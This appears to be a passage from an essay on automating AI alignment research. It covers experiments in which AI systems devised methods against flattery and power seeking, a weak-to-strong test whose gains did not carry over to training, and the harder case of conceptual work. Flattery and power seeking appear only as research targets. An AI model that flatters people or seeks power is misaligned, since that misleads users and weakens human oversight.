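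In those experiments, both starting and testing ideas became easier, as in the last row of the table. The AI systems did about as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from a person's idea. But they relied heavily on earlier research. 98% of their methods for reducing flattery followed one existing approach, and removing the initial literature review seemed to make the results worse. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model rated as novel, the winning methods were more original than the human ideas. The novel method worked much better than the usual one against power seeking in a broader audit, but worse against flattery.

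Anthropic's experiment shows how a cheap test can mislead. Two people spent seven days on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. The AI systems closed 97% after five more days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics tasks they hadn't seen, and less well on coding. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it in training Claude Sonnet 4.

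Most of the ideas that people complain are neglected are conceptual and have no benchmark. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, argues that conceptual research is harder to automate because it has no verifiable signal of progress. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also expects it to be harder to evaluate than experiments or proofs, since people check it mainly by thinking about it. Carlsmith hopes that automated experiments will help researchers find better ways to evaluate other kinds of work.

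For now, AI tools will probably make frameworks much less work to write but not much less work to test. In the model, that raises the break-even point to 9%, so old frameworks would have to be almost as promising as new ones. This assumes that quickly written frameworks are as good as slowly written ones. If only one in fifty of the quickly written ones is good, producing a developed framework from scratch takes 60 researcher-years, 50 of them spent on testing, compared with 15 from a backlog where one in ten is good.
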